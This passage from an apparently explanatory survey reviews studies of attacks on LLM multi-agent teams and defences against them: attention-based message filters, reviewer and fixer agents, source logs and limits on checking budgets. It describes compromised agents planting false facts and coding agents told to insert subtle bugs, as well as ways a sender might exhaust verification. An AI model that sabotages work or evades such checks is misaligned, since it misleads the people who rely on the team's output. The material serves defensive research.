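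Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, in which compromised agents sent answers from a weak model. A strong receiver can often tell when such an answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, but it is much less likely to notice a wrong but plausible count of buses.

### Attention-based trust management

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, also score messages on the receiving side, but from a model's internal activity instead of its written opinion. When a language model processes a token, it gives a weight to each earlier token, called *attention*. It does this in many parallel "heads" in each layer. The system gives a message and its context to Llama-3.1-8B, takes the attention α from the last token to each of the message's n tokens, and computes for every head and layer

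attention to the message = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers, one per head. Six small classifiers turn these numbers into the probabilities of six faults. The researchers trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, where each faulty message had exactly one kind of fault. This table shows how well a single threshold worked for each kind of fault.

| Fault | Faulty messages flagged | Other messages flagged |
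|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 99% | 2% |
| Unclear | 98% | 9% |
| Poorly written | 95% | 6% |
| Illogical | 95% | 9% |
| Biased | 93% | 10% |
| Factually false | 91% | 33% |

The factual score is the weakest, and it matters most for the bus report. If 10% of messages were factually false, only about 23% of the messages flagged as false would actually be false. The true figure may be higher, because some of the "other messages" have different faults, and these may be easier to mistake for false messages than ordinary ones are.

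For this score alone, the system therefore uses two thresholds, as Kiyani et al. do. It accepts messages that score below the lower threshold, rejects those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which can search Google. He et al. don't report how many messages fell in the middle band or how often the search gave the right verdict, so we don't know how much the two thresholds save.

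In tests with four published attacks on four sets of questions, the system flagged between 77% and 90% of malicious messages. When a model rated the same six qualities in writing, it flagged 50% to 68%. The system took 0.41 seconds to score a message, compared with 11.7 seconds for the written ratings.

One attack tried to make the team refuse its task. Filtering cut its success rate from 74–95% to 14–25%. The other three attacks introduced errors, and their effect is easier to compare with normal operation. The table below shows the share of final answers that were wrong, averaged over the question sets. The last two columns are also averaged over those three attacks.

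| Team structure | No attack, no filter | No attack, filter | Attack, no filter | Attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 40% | 42% | 66% | 48% |
| Fully connected | 36% | 39% | 60% | 44% |
| Tree | 38% | 40% | 56% | 44% |

The filter removed about two-thirds of the added errors in all three structures. It also blocked some good messages, which raised the error rate by 2.2 points on average when there was no attack. He et al. put this increase below 2%, but their results show increases of up to 4.1 points. On these figures, the filter reduces total errors only if attacks affect more than about 11% to 14% of questions. An operator who expects fewer attacks could still want the filter if a planted falsehood does more harm than an ordinary mistake.

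The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every compromised agent and no honest ones. The compromised agents in these tests were faulty most of the time, so the result doesn't show how well a record works against agents that send false messages only occasionally.

#### How far the filter depends on known faults

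The filter also catches malicious messages it wasn't trained on. None of the four attacks was in its training data, and it flagged 79% to 89% of malicious messages when the agents ran on GPT-4o and the scoring model stayed the same. When three of the four agents in a fully connected team were compromised, it flagged 75% to 84%.

The attention-based check is still limited to faults that show up in the attention pattern. One of the false facts in the training data is that Kim Jong-il is alive, which a model can recognize as false from what it has already learned. But a message with a wrong bus count can be relevant, clear, unbiased and well written, and the model has nothing to compare the count with. Catching that error depends on the outside search, which helps only if the message reaches the middle band.

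He et al. accept that false messages that closely resemble good ones are harder to detect, and that a lower threshold would catch more of them but also block more good messages. They discuss senders that adapt to the filter but don't test any. They argue partly from the assumption that an attacker couldn't reach the trust system from outside, which fails if the attack begins in the shared infrastructure.

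### How much damage one agent can do

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty at a time in six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent reports to the next, and by 10.5% in flat teams, where the agents all talk to one another. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent compares several versions of an answer. But the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams under the two methods of introducing errors, so the size of their advantage is unclear. The study also tested just two existing systems for each structure, and the systems had different prompts and numbers of agents.

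The kind of task mattered about as much as the structure. Code generation lost 22.6% and translation 4.7%.

Added checking recovered most of the lost accuracy. In one linear coding team, a faulty coder reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. Telling every agent to challenge what it received brought accuracy back to 70.7%, having an inspector read and correct every message brought it to 74.4%, and doing both brought it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Huang and colleagues also found that a sender's remarks about its own code could mislead the other agents, which is another reason to keep those remarks from the verifier.

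McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, asked whether a chain of agents is vulnerable because of its structure or only because it lacks a correction step. They told the engineer in a chain of software agents to introduce subtle bugs into its solutions to 164 short Python problems. In one version, the engineer's code was final. In the other, a reviewer read the code, and a "fixer" agent rewrote it only if the reviewer had found a fault. All the agents in a run used the same model.

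| Model | Honest engineer, no correction | Compromised, no correction | Compromised, reviewer and fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |

The largest Qwen model lost 53.7 points without correction, because a more capable model is also better at following an instruction to sabotage. Correction reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The extra agents did almost no harm when the engineer was honest, changing the number of solved problems by at most two.

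Across these four models, sabotage caused 212 failures without correction and 19 with it. More of the 19 came from repair than from detection. In 11 cases, the reviewer flagged the code but the fixer's version still failed. In seven, the reviewer approved faulty code. In one of those seven, it wrote out a passing result for an input on which the code fails, an error that a program running the code would not have made. In the last case, the reviewer was right, but another program parsed its verdict incorrectly.

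These results are probably close to a best case, because a reviewer can compare short code with its specification. McAllister and colleagues also compromised only the engineer, not the reviewer or the fixer.

Two later studies complicate the ranking of structures, though they examined general faults rather than malicious ones. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), linear and hierarchical teams failed in 94.6% and 94.7% of comparable runs with communication faults, while flat teams failed in 32.1%. The hierarchy lost its advantage because the needed evidence had only one route to the final agent, while the flat team had a second, direct one. But a second route doesn't help if both routes carry the same bad information, and silent failures, which raise no alarm, fell only from 17.6% of runs in linear teams to 16.6% in flat ones.

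*MA-Mesh* (2026) shows that a system needs a way to recover from faults as well as detect them. On web-development tasks with several injected faults, its full system had 49.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 17.6% without review between agents, and to 4.1% without a way to hand a failed agent's role to another agent.

### Protections that don't depend on the sender

Scores computed by the receiver have the most direct evidence, from experiments by Lee and He and their colleagues. The random checks of confident messages described earlier also don't depend on the sender's signal. Checks against external sources have some support as part of a larger defense. Jamshidi combined them with trust weights and the isolation of unreliable agents, which cut the hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.072. In the scale-free network, the reproduction number fell to 0.92, low enough for a false claim to die out.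 These results don't show how much the external checks contributed.

A *source record* stores where each claim came from. Yang and colleagues point out that even when every exchange between agents is valid by itself, summaries and handovers can lose the origin that a later decision needs. The record protects against a compromised sender only if the system writes it, for example by logging which file the research agent opened, because a citation supplied by the agent could also be false.

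With such a log, a verifier can open the transport table without asking the research agent where to look. Two messages that trace back to the same table count as one piece of evidence. If the table later turns out to be altered, the operator can find the 70% figure and everything else built on it. But the log can't show that the table was altered. Detecting that would require an independent source, such as the vehicle register. The gain from Co-Sight's record of facts came from a test with honest agents, so it doesn't measure protection against tampering.

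The last protection concerns the checking budget, because a sender that causes many needless alarms uses up checks that other messages need. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) proves for teams of robots that a report's guaranteed minimum chance of being checked rises with the spare budget and falls as more reports compete for it.

Suppose the system of 200 messages can run only its usual 56 checks, and its ten agents normally cause between five and six alarms each. If one agent then triggers an alarm with all 20 of its messages, there are about 70 alarms for 56 checks. If the system picks which alarms to check at random, about ten alarms from the other nine agents go unchecked, and about three of those messages are wrong. A limit of six checks per sender would leave the other agents with almost all of their usual checks.

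The system should hold or drop messages that exceed the limit, because accepting them unchecked would let a sender avoid verification by exceeding it. An honest agent with a run of difficult tasks would also reach the limit and have to wait. None of the experiments above measured such a limit by itself. The closest is the agent record of He and colleagues, since removing a sender also ends its demand for checks.
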